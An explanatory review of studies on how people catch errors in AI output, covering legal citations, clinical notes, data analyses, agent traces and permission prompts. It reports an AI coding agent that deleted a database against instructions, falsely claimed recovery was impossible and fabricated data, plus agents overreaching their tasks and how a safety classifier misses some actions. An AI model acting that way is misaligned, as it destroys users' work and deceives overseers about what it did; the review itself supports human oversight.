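The participants were not specialists and had no stake in the data beyond a small payment, so a professional who has to answer for the result might be more careful. The researchers planted the errors at a rate of 30%, which is higher than in many real tasks. People tend to look harder when they keep finding errors, so detection could be lower where errors are rare.

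The explanations were also unusually likely to mislead. The prompt told the model to justify the answer even when it was wrong, and the model, GPT-OSS-20B, was fairly small. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, and the researchers kept those objections. But participants had been told that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, so they had reason to trust the explanations more than they should have. A stronger model with a neutral prompt would probably mislead people less, and Irons and colleagues cite promising results for explanations that argue both for and against a claim. The 41% is best read as showing what can happen when a tool argues for its own answer.

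The researchers discarded an article from a participant's results if the person had hardly opened the evidence for it. This probably inflated the detection rates for all three groups, since many users don't look at the evidence.

### Citations in court filings

Lawyers check claims against documents that anyone in the case can look up. A brief states a legal proposition and cites an earlier case for it, often with the exact page. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) draws on court decisions about invented citations to sort the errors into five kinds:

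- the case does not exist;
- the case name and the reference belong to two different real cases;
- the page number is wrong;
- the quotation is not in the judgment;
- the brief misstates what the court decided.

A lawyer can find errors of the first two kinds in about a minute by searching a legal database. For the others, the lawyer has to open the judgment. A misstated decision takes longest to check, because the brief's exact sentence may appear on the cited page in an argument the court later rejected, which the lawyer can discover only by reading the surrounding text.

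Many people submit court filings without doing even the quick search. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Some of the errors were in judges' orders. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking propositions from an AI tool in the legal database Westlaw without confirming them.

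A specialist tool makes the check easier to skip, because its answers come with real cases attached. *Commit or Abstain?* cites an evaluation of commercial legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering. The tools still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although vendors had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. The State Bar of California has proposed a rule that would require lawyers to verify that a cited authority exists and that the citation is accurate.

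The tracker doesn't measure how good lawyers are at this, because it contains only errors that somebody noticed and doesn't count the drafts that lawyers corrected before filing. It mostly shows what happens when nobody checks. A real case cited with the wrong page number is also much less likely to end up in it than an invented case, because the opposing lawyer will still find the case when she looks it up. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that language models also accept citations to the right case but the wrong page.

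### Drafts that clinicians sign

At least one study has directly measured whether physicians catch errors in replies drafted by AI. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers then checked whether the errors remained, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

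Medical Economics reports that 19 of the 20 physicians sent at least one reply containing an error. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 participants did not adequately address the errors. If that range applies to each of the four errors separately, only 25% to 35% of the physicians detected each one. This is lower than the rate derived for the CSIRO explanation group, even though the physicians were experts working in their own field. The comparison is rough, because the physicians had to notice the errors while answering messages, whereas the CSIRO participants had been asked to judge each answer.

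Biro's physicians had the patient's message in front of them. Physicians who use an AI scribe often have only their memory of the visit to check the draft against, because it describes a conversation and the system may not keep a recording or transcript they can consult. Memory may be enough to catch a glaring mistake. *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026) lists errors flagged in a pilot at a Californian hospital system, including a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who did not have it and an instruction to start taking aspirin that nobody had prescribed. But a physician who sees twenty patients in a day may not notice that a note leaves out a new symptom the third patient mentioned, because she may have forgotten it herself.

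*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* compared AI drafts with the final notes from 200 visits. Clinicians most often edited orders such as laboratory tests (40.0%), followed by symptoms (30.3%), prescriptions (27.3%) and diagnoses (25.9%). They changed style much less often (7.2%), which suggests that they read the drafts for content. The edits don't show how many errors clinicians left in, and some added detail to statements that were already correct.

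In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for accidental omissions and inclusions, hallucinations and bias. Such ratings can count only the errors that the physician noticed. *From authoring to editing* concludes that published studies of AI scribes have mostly measured time and workload, and have not measured whether clinicians catch the errors. Hospitals that rely on a physician's signature as the safeguard therefore don't know what share of errors physicians catch before signing.

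Links to the source may help readers check a summary. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes summaries for patients with heart failure in which key details link to the original documents. In a small pilot, physicians who relied on these summaries often reviewed records faster without losing accuracy. The summaries also follow a fixed list of questions for the disease, so if kidney function is on the list but not in the summary, the physician can see that it is missing.

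### Data analyses

When a model analyses a spreadsheet, the reader has to check the method as well as the numbers. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find the flaws in eight analyses of a television maker's sales. The participants saw a prose account of the method and results but not the code, and could check it only against the question and what they knew about marketing. Virk and Liu warned them in the instructions that the AI often made mistakes, and gave the three best performers a bonus.

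Participants did not catch any flaw consistently, and all of them missed some serious ones. In one task, the model had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 and tested only $1,000. Only half of the participants noticed, although doing so takes no technical knowledge. In another, the model explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, and most participants, who were marketing professionals, did not object. Participants were better at spotting a wrong step than a missing one. For example, none of them named the variables the model should have added to its sales forecast.

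Some participants also objected to things that were correct. One wanted a larger share of the data for testing the forecast than for building it, which is the reverse of normal practice.

In a second survey with 18 new participants, Virk and Liu listed the model's method as separate steps. This time eight of nine people noticed that the model had tested only one price. When each step also came with two alternative methods, only four of nine noticed, perhaps because the technical alternatives distracted them. The alternatives seemed to help on other tasks, and the groups were too small for the results to be conclusive. The analyses came from Llama 3.1, an older model, but people may well have the same difficulty noticing a missing step in analyses from newer models.

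Showing people the steps and results behind a number can work very well if the display also marks the error. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) had 90 people whose jobs involve data analysis rate ten statements about visitors to an online shop, four of which were wrong. Two misreported a correct result, for example by changing "1,844 times higher" to "over 2,000 times higher". For the other two, the analysis had skipped a filter. One of these gave 45% as the share of visits by people aged 45 to 70 that came from email, but 45% was the share for all ages.

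Participants rated each statement from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate):

| What participants saw | Correct statements | Wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| The statement only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| The statement with the code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| The statement with the cited steps, errors marked in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

People with nothing to check against rated the wrong statements slightly higher than the correct ones. Seeing the code made people doubtful, but on average they did not reject the wrong statements. One participant who saw the code thought the facts "mostly matched the code outputs" and considered them accurate. A missing filter is easy to overlook in code because every line that is there may be correct.

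The impressive result in the last row comes from an experiment in which the system had already found the errors and coloured them red, so it tested whether people believe a correct warning. It did not test whether they would notice the missing age filter in an unmarked list of steps, or what they would do if the system marked a wrong number as correct. The CSIRO result for explanations suggests that many would accept the wrong number.

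Specialists working on their own data often look beyond what the AI shows them. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) observed ten biologists who used an AI agent to analyse images of tissue. In a typical step, the agent traces the outline of each cell, and the biologist checks the outlines by laying them over the original image. All ten looked at images to judge the agent's work, and four opened their data in a separate image viewer. The agent produced 75 visualisations across the ten sessions, but none was interactive, so the biologists could not zoom in on a doubtful cell. One biologist got a usable view only 24 minutes after the first failed attempt.

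These delays count toward the cost of a check (c in the cost rule). The biologists put up with them because the original image could reveal an error that the agent's own plots might have hidden. The study had no planted errors, so it can't measure how many the biologists missed.

Experts can still agree with a wrong answer. Hugie and colleagues cite a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI estimate. The experts gave more weight to an inaccurate AI estimate when it matched the error they had already made.

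## Checking what an agent says it did

When an agent fills in a spreadsheet, moves files or puts a pizza in an online cart, it changes something that a person can go and look at. A reviewer who comes to the work after the agent has finished can check it in this order:

1. Inspect the result itself: open the file, compare it with the old version, count the rows, reload the page.
2. Find the few steps in the trace that decided the result, and read their tool outputs.
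3. Look for assumptions that the agent made, and for anything it searched for and did not find.

The agent's summary gives a reviewer a list of claims to check, but it is the weakest evidence that they are true. It can repeat a tool's errors, and the model can add its own. The tool outputs are better evidence because the model did not write them. The result of the agent's work is usually better still, because the reviewer can see it without relying on the agent's tools.

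In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the participant who believed the log about the pizza order relied on the agent's own description, although checking the cart would have taken a few seconds.

### Inspecting the result

Suppose the bookkeeper asks an agent to enter her 47 invoices in a spreadsheet ledger and move the files to a folder called "Processed". The agent reports, "I entered all 47 invoices and moved the files."

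She opens the ledger and counts 47 new rows. But when she sorts them by invoice number, one number appears twice, so the ledger contains only 46 of the 47 invoices. The agent never entered the missing one but still moved its file to the "Processed" folder, where nobody would have looked for it again. She then compares the ledger with yesterday's copy and finds that the agent also "corrected" a supplier's name in a row from March, which she did not ask it to do. Her payment software no longer recognises that supplier.

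A count is a good first check because it is quick, but two errors can cancel each other out, as the duplicate and the missing invoice did here. Comparing versions shows every change, wanted or not, but it can't show a change that the agent should have made and didn't.

| The agent reports | State check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| "I updated the price list." | Compare the new file with the old version | A price that should have changed and didn't |
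| "I saved all the recipes to a spreadsheet." | Count the rows and compare the number with the website | One recipe listed twice and another missing |
| "The pizza is in your cart." | Reload the cart page | The wrong size, unless she reads the details |
| "I sent Ms Weber the contract." | Open the sent message and its attachment | Whether the message arrived |
| "All tests pass." | Run the tests on the delivered files | Faults that no test covers |

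Each of these checks goes to the file, page or program directly. Asking the agent whether the pizza is really in the cart only produces another statement from the model. (Software can make many of the same comparisons automatically.)

To compare versions, the reviewer needs the old one. Shared online documents usually keep a version history, but an ordinary folder often doesn't, so she may have to save a copy before the agent starts. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends using a fixed script instead of the agent to make critical changes such as database updates. The script can save the original state in an "undo file" and record what it changed and when, so the reviewer has a record that the model did not write.

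### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent on the coding platform Replit. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's database, although Lemkin had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The database held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent then claimed that a rollback was impossible and that it had "destroyed all database versions".

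The data was recoverable. "The rollback did work," Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that checkpoints had reversed the deletion. A checkpoint is a snapshot of the whole project that Replit saves automatically while the agent works.

The agent had claimed that it deleted the data and that recovery was impossible, and each claim needed its own check. Lemkin could confirm the deletion by opening the database. He could test the claim about recovery by restoring the last checkpoint from before the deletion. The Stack points out that, according to Replit's quick-start guide, a rollback also reverted database changes. This gave him a reason to doubt the agent, but he would still need to look in the list of checkpoints for a suitable one and inspect the restored data to see whether it was intact.

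After restoring the checkpoint, Lemkin could count the executives and expect 1,206. He would also need to look up a few people he knew to be in the database, because a database full of invented people can pass a check that only tests whether it is empty. This agent had a record of inventing data. According to TechTarget, Lemkin had complained on the eighth day that it was covering up bugs with "fake data, fake reports". Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, writes that it also fabricated 4,000 user records to cover the damage.

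Replit's spokesperson said that the agent gave the wrong answer because it had hallucinated, and that the company had since made the agent search Replit's documentation. SaaStr adds that the agent previously had no access to the internal documentation on backups. With access, it should describe the rollback function more accurately, but documentation can't show which snapshots a particular user has.

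Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a statement from the agent. A challenge might have made the agent look again, or it might have produced another confident answer. Opening the list of checkpoints takes about a minute and doesn't depend on the agent, so in the cost rule c was tiny, while L was the whole database.

Much of the public record comes from Lemkin's own posts, and The Stack notes that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The app was only a demo, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, although Lemkin had put about 100 hours into it. But he and Replit agree that the agent was wrong about recovery.

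The same check works differently on Replit today because the company now keeps the development database separate from the one that serves an app's users. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, a rollback restores the development database only if the user selects it, and never restores the users' database. Someone who lost users' data and tried only a rollback would find the data still missing and could wrongly conclude that the agent was right.

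To recover users' data, she has to open the database settings and look for "point-in-time recovery", which can return the database to any second within a set period. Replit's *Data recovery* gives the standard period as seven days, but she can shorten it to six hours or switch the feature off. If she believes a false claim that recovery is impossible, the period may end before she tries to recover the data.

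She should also be careful with the restore, because it replaces the current data, and if she picks too early a time, she can't move forward again. The database company Neon describes a preview for checkpoints that loads the old code and data into a temporary environment, where a user can inspect them before replacing anything.

A claim that an action can be undone also needs checking, preferably before the agent acts. Devvret Rishi of the data-security company Rubrik warned in IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to reverse.

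### Finding the steps that decided the result

The bookkeeper can tell from her ledger which invoice is missing, but she needs the agent's trace to find out why. She searches it for the invoice's file name, finds nothing, and sees that the agent opened the neighbouring file twice. This was a single mistake, and her sorted list would have shown any others like it. If the agent had opened the right file but the file reader had returned the wrong text, she would also have reason to distrust the amounts in other rows.

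Other tasks leave no changed file or page. If a family asks how much an annual pass to an aquarium would save, the only result is a number. The family could check it by working out the saving from the aquarium's website, but then they would be doing the agent's task themselves. The trace can reduce that work if they can find the right steps in it.

Most steps in an agent's trace aren't needed to check its answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 traces of agents that searched, filtered and compared things on websites. Two researchers separately marked as evidence each step that someone would need to trace or verify the answer, such as a search term, a filter or a price. The traces averaged 12.26 steps, of which 3.09 were evidence. The rest were mostly homepages, scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. The marking took about 20 hours in total, or roughly twelve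 minutes per trace, which is far longer than most users would spend.

A reviewer can find the evidence faster by working backwards. For each number or name in the answer, she looks for the tool output where it first appears, then checks the place, dates, filters, sort order and any result limit in the search that produced it. If a number first appears in the agent's own prose, the agent either calculated it or made it up.

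People rarely work this way when an interface simply shows them everything. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent with a detailed display of its plan, actions and screenshots. They ran three set tasks at once and could change the plan, take over the browser or try again. Even so, many of the results were wrong:

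- one of nine attempts to put a pizza in a cart;
- five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers;
- ten of twelve attempts to work out the saving from an aquarium pass.

In most of the failed appetiser searches, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetiser section, although its heading was visible on the screen. Looking at that screenshot could have revealed the problem. But participants found the display long and repetitive, and several looked only at the final result, or looked at the rest only if something in the result seemed wrong. During the aquarium task, one participant noticed that the agent was not on the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

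### Why a reasonable process misled people

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter displays, each linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to the evidence. A requirements display listed the conditions a correct answer had to meet, with a check mark next to each one fulfilled, and then the agent's assumptions. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct and could open the full trace at any time.

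| Display | Accuracy on wrong outputs | Accuracy on correct outputs | Seconds per wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 294 |
| Requirements | 65% | 100% | 542 |

Users of the requirements display did best but took the longest on wrong outputs. They also went back to the full trace most often, which may explain some of their success.

The ranking is weak evidence about the displays. Each display had its own tasks, two with wrong outputs and one with a correct one, so the flowchart may simply have had harder errors. The percentages for wrong outputs correspond to 9, 12 and 15 right judgments out of 23. (On some tasks, "insufficient information" also counted as right.)

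Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more informative. Six of the twelve justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. "I think I could follow a similar process as it did," one wrote. Others accepted a wrong answer because they saw evidence for it and didn't notice that the evidence was incomplete.

A plan can be sensible even when the agent has carried out one step badly. For the invoice total, a flowchart would show "list the files, read the files, add the amounts" whether the listing tool returned 20 names or 47. A reviewer who asks herself whether she would have done it this way will say yes in both cases. The flowchart could reveal that the agent skipped a step, such as opening the files, but to find the missing invoices she has to see how many names the tool returned.

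Participants did sometimes catch errors by looking at the agent's steps. One noticed that an agent looking for hiking trails recommended by parents had never read the reviews to see whether the reviewers had children. It helped to compare the steps with the conditions in the request, as this participant did, and not just with a general idea of how such a search should go.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then combined the requirements display with the full trace, so that clicking on a requirement led to the relevant text and screenshot. In their third study, twelve new participants used this interface for four tasks and the standard display for four others. Half of the outputs were wrong. The researchers rotated the tasks between the two displays, which makes this a much fairer comparison than the second study.

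| | Standard display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all outputs | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| *Derived:* wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| *Derived:* correct outputs rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct output (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Accuracy differed by only two judgments out of 48. The estimated effect was 0.18 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the data are compatible with no effect, a moderate loss or a large gain.

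The derived rows suggest that participants caught errors equally often with both displays, despite this small difference. With the new interface, they made 11 wrong judgments, and the published results include no rejected correct outputs, so all 11 were missed errors. With the standard display, they made 13, but the confidence figures show that two of those were rejections of correct outputs, which also leaves 11 missed errors. The detection rate was therefore 54% with both displays.

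The new interface seemed to help people catch errors faster (230 seconds on average, against 271), but with 13 cases on each side, the difference could be chance. The rise in confidence is more worrying. With the standard display, people were much less sure of the wrong outputs they accepted than of the correct ones, so a reviewer could have used her doubt to decide what to check again. With the new interface, that difference disappeared. The estimate for missed errors is based on only 22 judgments, and its interval barely excludes no effect.

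Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the check marks may have contributed to this false confidence. They set the marks by hand, based on what the agent had written in its trace. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, that requirement still got a green check mark. The mark looked to the reviewer like the result of a check, but it only repeated the claim she was supposed to check.

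Participants also tended to check what was easy to check. Nine of the twelve checked calculations, and several compared the screenshots with the text, but they missed errors elsewhere in the process. For example, checking the addition would not reveal that one of the prices was for the wrong day.

These people may have been more careful than ordinary users. They knew they were looking for errors, and many redid the task themselves in the browser. Redoing the task may also have hidden a real difference between the displays, because people who repeat the whole search depend less on what the interface shows.

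### Showing a reviewer only the evidence

HANSEL, the system Zhang and colleagues built, cuts the trace down to the pages the answer is based on. A language model reads the request, the answer and the trace, picks out these pages and marks the relevant passages. HANSEL then opens each page in a working browser window, repeats the agent's clicks and filters, and highlights the marked passages in red.

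In one example, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The agent applies the student filter and sorts by price, but searches in Highland Park, a different city. The reconstructed page highlights the wrong place name, and the reviewer can replace it with "Detroit" to get the correct results with the other filters still set.

This is close to a state check because she sees the website itself rather than the agent's account of it. But the website may have changed since the agent used it, so a correct answer can look wrong if, for example, an apartment is no longer listed.

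Zhang and colleagues compared the pages that HANSEL selected with those that the two researchers had marked by hand. HANSEL selected 227 pages, of which 182 were evidence (80.2% precision), and missed another 29 evidence pages (86.3% recall).

An irrelevant page takes a reviewer a few seconds to dismiss, but a missing page may be the one with the mistake, and nothing in the extract shows her that it is missing. If HANSEL's misses were independent, it would show her both pages behind a two-page answer, which is about the average, only 74% of the time.

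She can reduce this risk by comparing the extract with her request. For the apartment search, she needs to see the right city, the student filter and the sort order. If one of them doesn't appear on any page, she has to open the full trace to find out whether the agent skipped that step or HANSEL left it out.

Even perfect recall would not reveal a better source that the agent never opened, because the figure counts only pages the agent visited. The researchers also did not count failed attempts or blocked pages as evidence, and the model in HANSEL has instructions to leave out blocked pages and abandoned plans. If an aquarium's price page failed to load and the agent took an old price from a travel blog, the extract would show the blog but not the failure that led the agent to it.

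In a test of HANSEL, fourteen people worked on eight tasks, half of which the agent had answered incorrectly. They used HANSEL for four tasks and a standard display, which showed the answer and links to its sources, for the other four. They could read the step-by-step trace in both. They had to submit the correct answer, so someone who noticed an error but could not fix it was counted as wrong.

| | Standard display | HANSEL |
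|---|---|---|
| Correct submissions, all tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Correct submissions, agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Correct submissions, agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Seconds per correct submission | 167.7 | 130.4 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, people submitted correct answers in 19 out of 28 cases with HANSEL, compared with 17 without it. People using HANSEL still submitted a wrong answer in nearly a third of these cases.

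The time saving was significant, but the main analysis covers only the 88 tasks that participants completed correctly. This could be misleading because it leaves out the time people spent on checks that ended in a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with all 112 tasks and found almost the same saving, about 45 seconds after adjusting for the task and the person.

Session recordings show that people using the standard display often spent time repeating the agent's search in their own browser, sometimes copying its filters one by one. Of the tasks completed correctly, people finished half without leaving the interface when they used HANSEL, and 2 of 42 when they used the standard display.

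HANSEL therefore reduced the effort of checking (c in the cost rule), but there is no clear evidence that it raised the detection rate d. The large rise in confidence resembles the one in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues observed a possible reason. Some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions, and accepted the answer without examining whether those actions were correct. A researcher was present throughout and had asked for correct answers, so people working alone may check even less.

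### Assumptions and missing information

An agent can carry out every step correctly and still answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked. The aquarium's prices vary by day, and it has special prices for Washington State residents. The request did not specify where the family lived or how to account for the varying prices. The agent usually assumed that the family lived outside the state, and only two of the twelve participants in the first study noticed. Three participants noticed that the price depended on the day, and they wanted different calculations, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only.

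Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that the agent made different assumptions about where the family lived. At the Seattle Children's Museum, where all the prices are on one page, it consistently assumed that they lived in Washington. At the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box, it consistently assumed that they didn't. It seems to have chosen whichever option needed no extra click. Boxes left unticked and menus left on their first option are therefore good places to look for assumptions.

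Such choices are hard to see in a trace because the agent did nothing. Before reading the answer, it helps to list the details that could change it, such as people, places, dates and currency. For example, three of the invoices in the bookkeeper's ledger might be in Swiss francs. If the agent converted them at today's exchange rate and her firm uses the rate on the invoice date, the rows will look complete and the arithmetic will be right, but the amounts will be wrong.

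Participants liked seeing a list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. But the researchers in these studies wrote the lists by hand. If an agent writes its own list, a short one may mean that it made few assumptions or that it left some out. Two participants in the third study were suspicious of short lists for this reason.

Failed searches need the same attention. "I found no late-payment penalty" could mean that the agent read the whole contract, or that it searched for "penalty" in a document that uses the word "surcharge". The reviewer can look up the search term in the trace and try another one. She can also use the agent's search tool to look for something she knows is in the contract. If the tool doesn't find it, its failure to find a penalty is weak evidence that there isn't one.

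One participant in the second study preferred the requirements display because it showed what the agent could not find. The participant said the other two displays conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". The third study's interface therefore marked requirements with a yellow question mark if the agent could not confirm them and a red cross if the evidence contradicted them. Reviewers who see a yellow mark know to look elsewhere, and a red cross means the answer is probably wrong.

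Sometimes an agent gives an answer without evidence. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia. Its reasoning included the note "Answering using domain knowledge", and it named a bar without relying on any page it had visited. A reviewer could not tell this from the answer alone. HANSEL would have no evidence page to show for the answer, so she would know to look up the bar herself.

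## Approving an agent's actions before they run

Checking the result is too late if an agent has already deleted the only copy of a file or emailed it to the wrong person. Many harnesses therefore pause before certain tool calls and ask a person to allow or refuse them. This request, called a permission prompt, usually shows the proposed command, often with a short description of its purpose. The person has to decide whether the command will do what the description says and whether she wants that done.

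Suppose the bookkeeper asks an agent to give her 47 invoices tidier names. The agent writes a small program and asks to run it. The prompt shows the command `python3 rename_invoices.py` and the description "Rename each invoice by date and supplier". The program itself is in a file that the prompt doesn't display:

```
for invoice in folder.glob("*.pdf"):
    date, supplier = read_header(invoice)
    invoice.replace(folder / f"{date} {supplier}.pdf")
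```

In Python, `replace` gives a file a new name and overwrites any file that already has that name. If a supplier sent two invoices on the same day, one overwrites the other, and the folder ends up with 46 files. The command looks harmless, and the description matches what the agent meant to do. To foresee the loss, the bookkeeper would have to open the program, know what `replace` does, and know that two of her invoices share a date and a supplier.

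Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of `python3 setup.py`, a command that looks routine but runs whatever code `setup.py` contains. Seeing the whole command doesn't always help. When they asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file, the approval prompt showed a script of several lines that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. The prompt also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, the part that makes the change. Accepting would have let Codex edit other files the same way without asking.

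### How people answer the prompts

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had a flaw that could lead to this. Problems with user review contributed in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect clear (some reports are in both groups). Most of these users had therefore chosen not to be prompted. The reports can't show how often prompts prevent damage, since people who refuse a harmful command have little reason to post about it.

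Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Even careful reviewers could approve that many if nearly all of the commands are harmless and wanted.

But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, perhaps because a plan in prose is easier to judge than a command. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a user may reject a plan to change one detail, and a plan contains more to disagree with than a command that lists files.

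Many commands run without an approval prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover every Python or JavaScript program, so they would let the bookkeeper's renaming program run before the bookkeeper had seen it. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

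Many developers admit in surveys that they don't read permission prompts closely. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 practitioners about permissions. 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. About three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, but this only helps if the prompt shows that the command will do one of those things.

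People who carefully check an agent's code may still pay little attention to its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of those 105, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. These approvals weren't necessarily mistakes, since it can be sensible to approve a familiar, low-risk action quickly.

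In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, but a survey can't show what caused it. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of old and new code) reported more careful approval for four of seven action types, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

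### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, which approval rates and surveys don't show, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

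The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 planted commands, a detection rate of 13.6%. The classifier behind Claude Code's "auto mode", a language model that allows or blocks tool calls in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

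| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Between them, the testers and the classifier blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. Using both would therefore raise the detection rate by 76 percentage points over a person alone, but by only 0.6 points over the classifier alone.

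The testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5.2%), compared with 14.6% of those it caught. If the testers and the classifier had made their errors independently, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 (13.6%). The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times if each command was a separate case. If the study used the same few commands repeatedly, one difficult command could account for much of the gap.

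The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed level. This looks like approval fatigue, a loss of attention from answering many prompts in a row. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the planted command's position, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue also can't fully explain the missed commands, because testers missed about 83% of them even early in a session.

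### How much weight the comparison can bear

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the study to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had no stake in the files. A developer whose own database is at risk may check commands more carefully, and she knows better than a hired tester which ones are out of place.

The study also gives no false rejection rate for either side. An earlier account, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier at that time wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. But the classifier also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user authorised.

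These two rates depend on each other. The classifier starts with a fast filter, which on its own wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the filter flagged. It removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. When the classifier blocks something by mistake, the agent usually finds another way to continue, so the mistake does little harm. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

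In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Users have an advantage over any classifier because they know what they meant, but they have little chance to use it in a study that plants clearly dangerous commands.

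The classifier also did better in real use, but this evidence is less conclusive. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve each action by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

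Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that serve real users) themselves. This advice is reasonable, but reviewers may catch very little if they just click through the usual prompts. They need to check what the change will affect, at a time when they aren't also answering dozens of routine requests.

### Rules that people write in advance

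People could decide beforehand what an agent may do instead of answering every prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other 7, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, were overreach because they went beyond those tasks.

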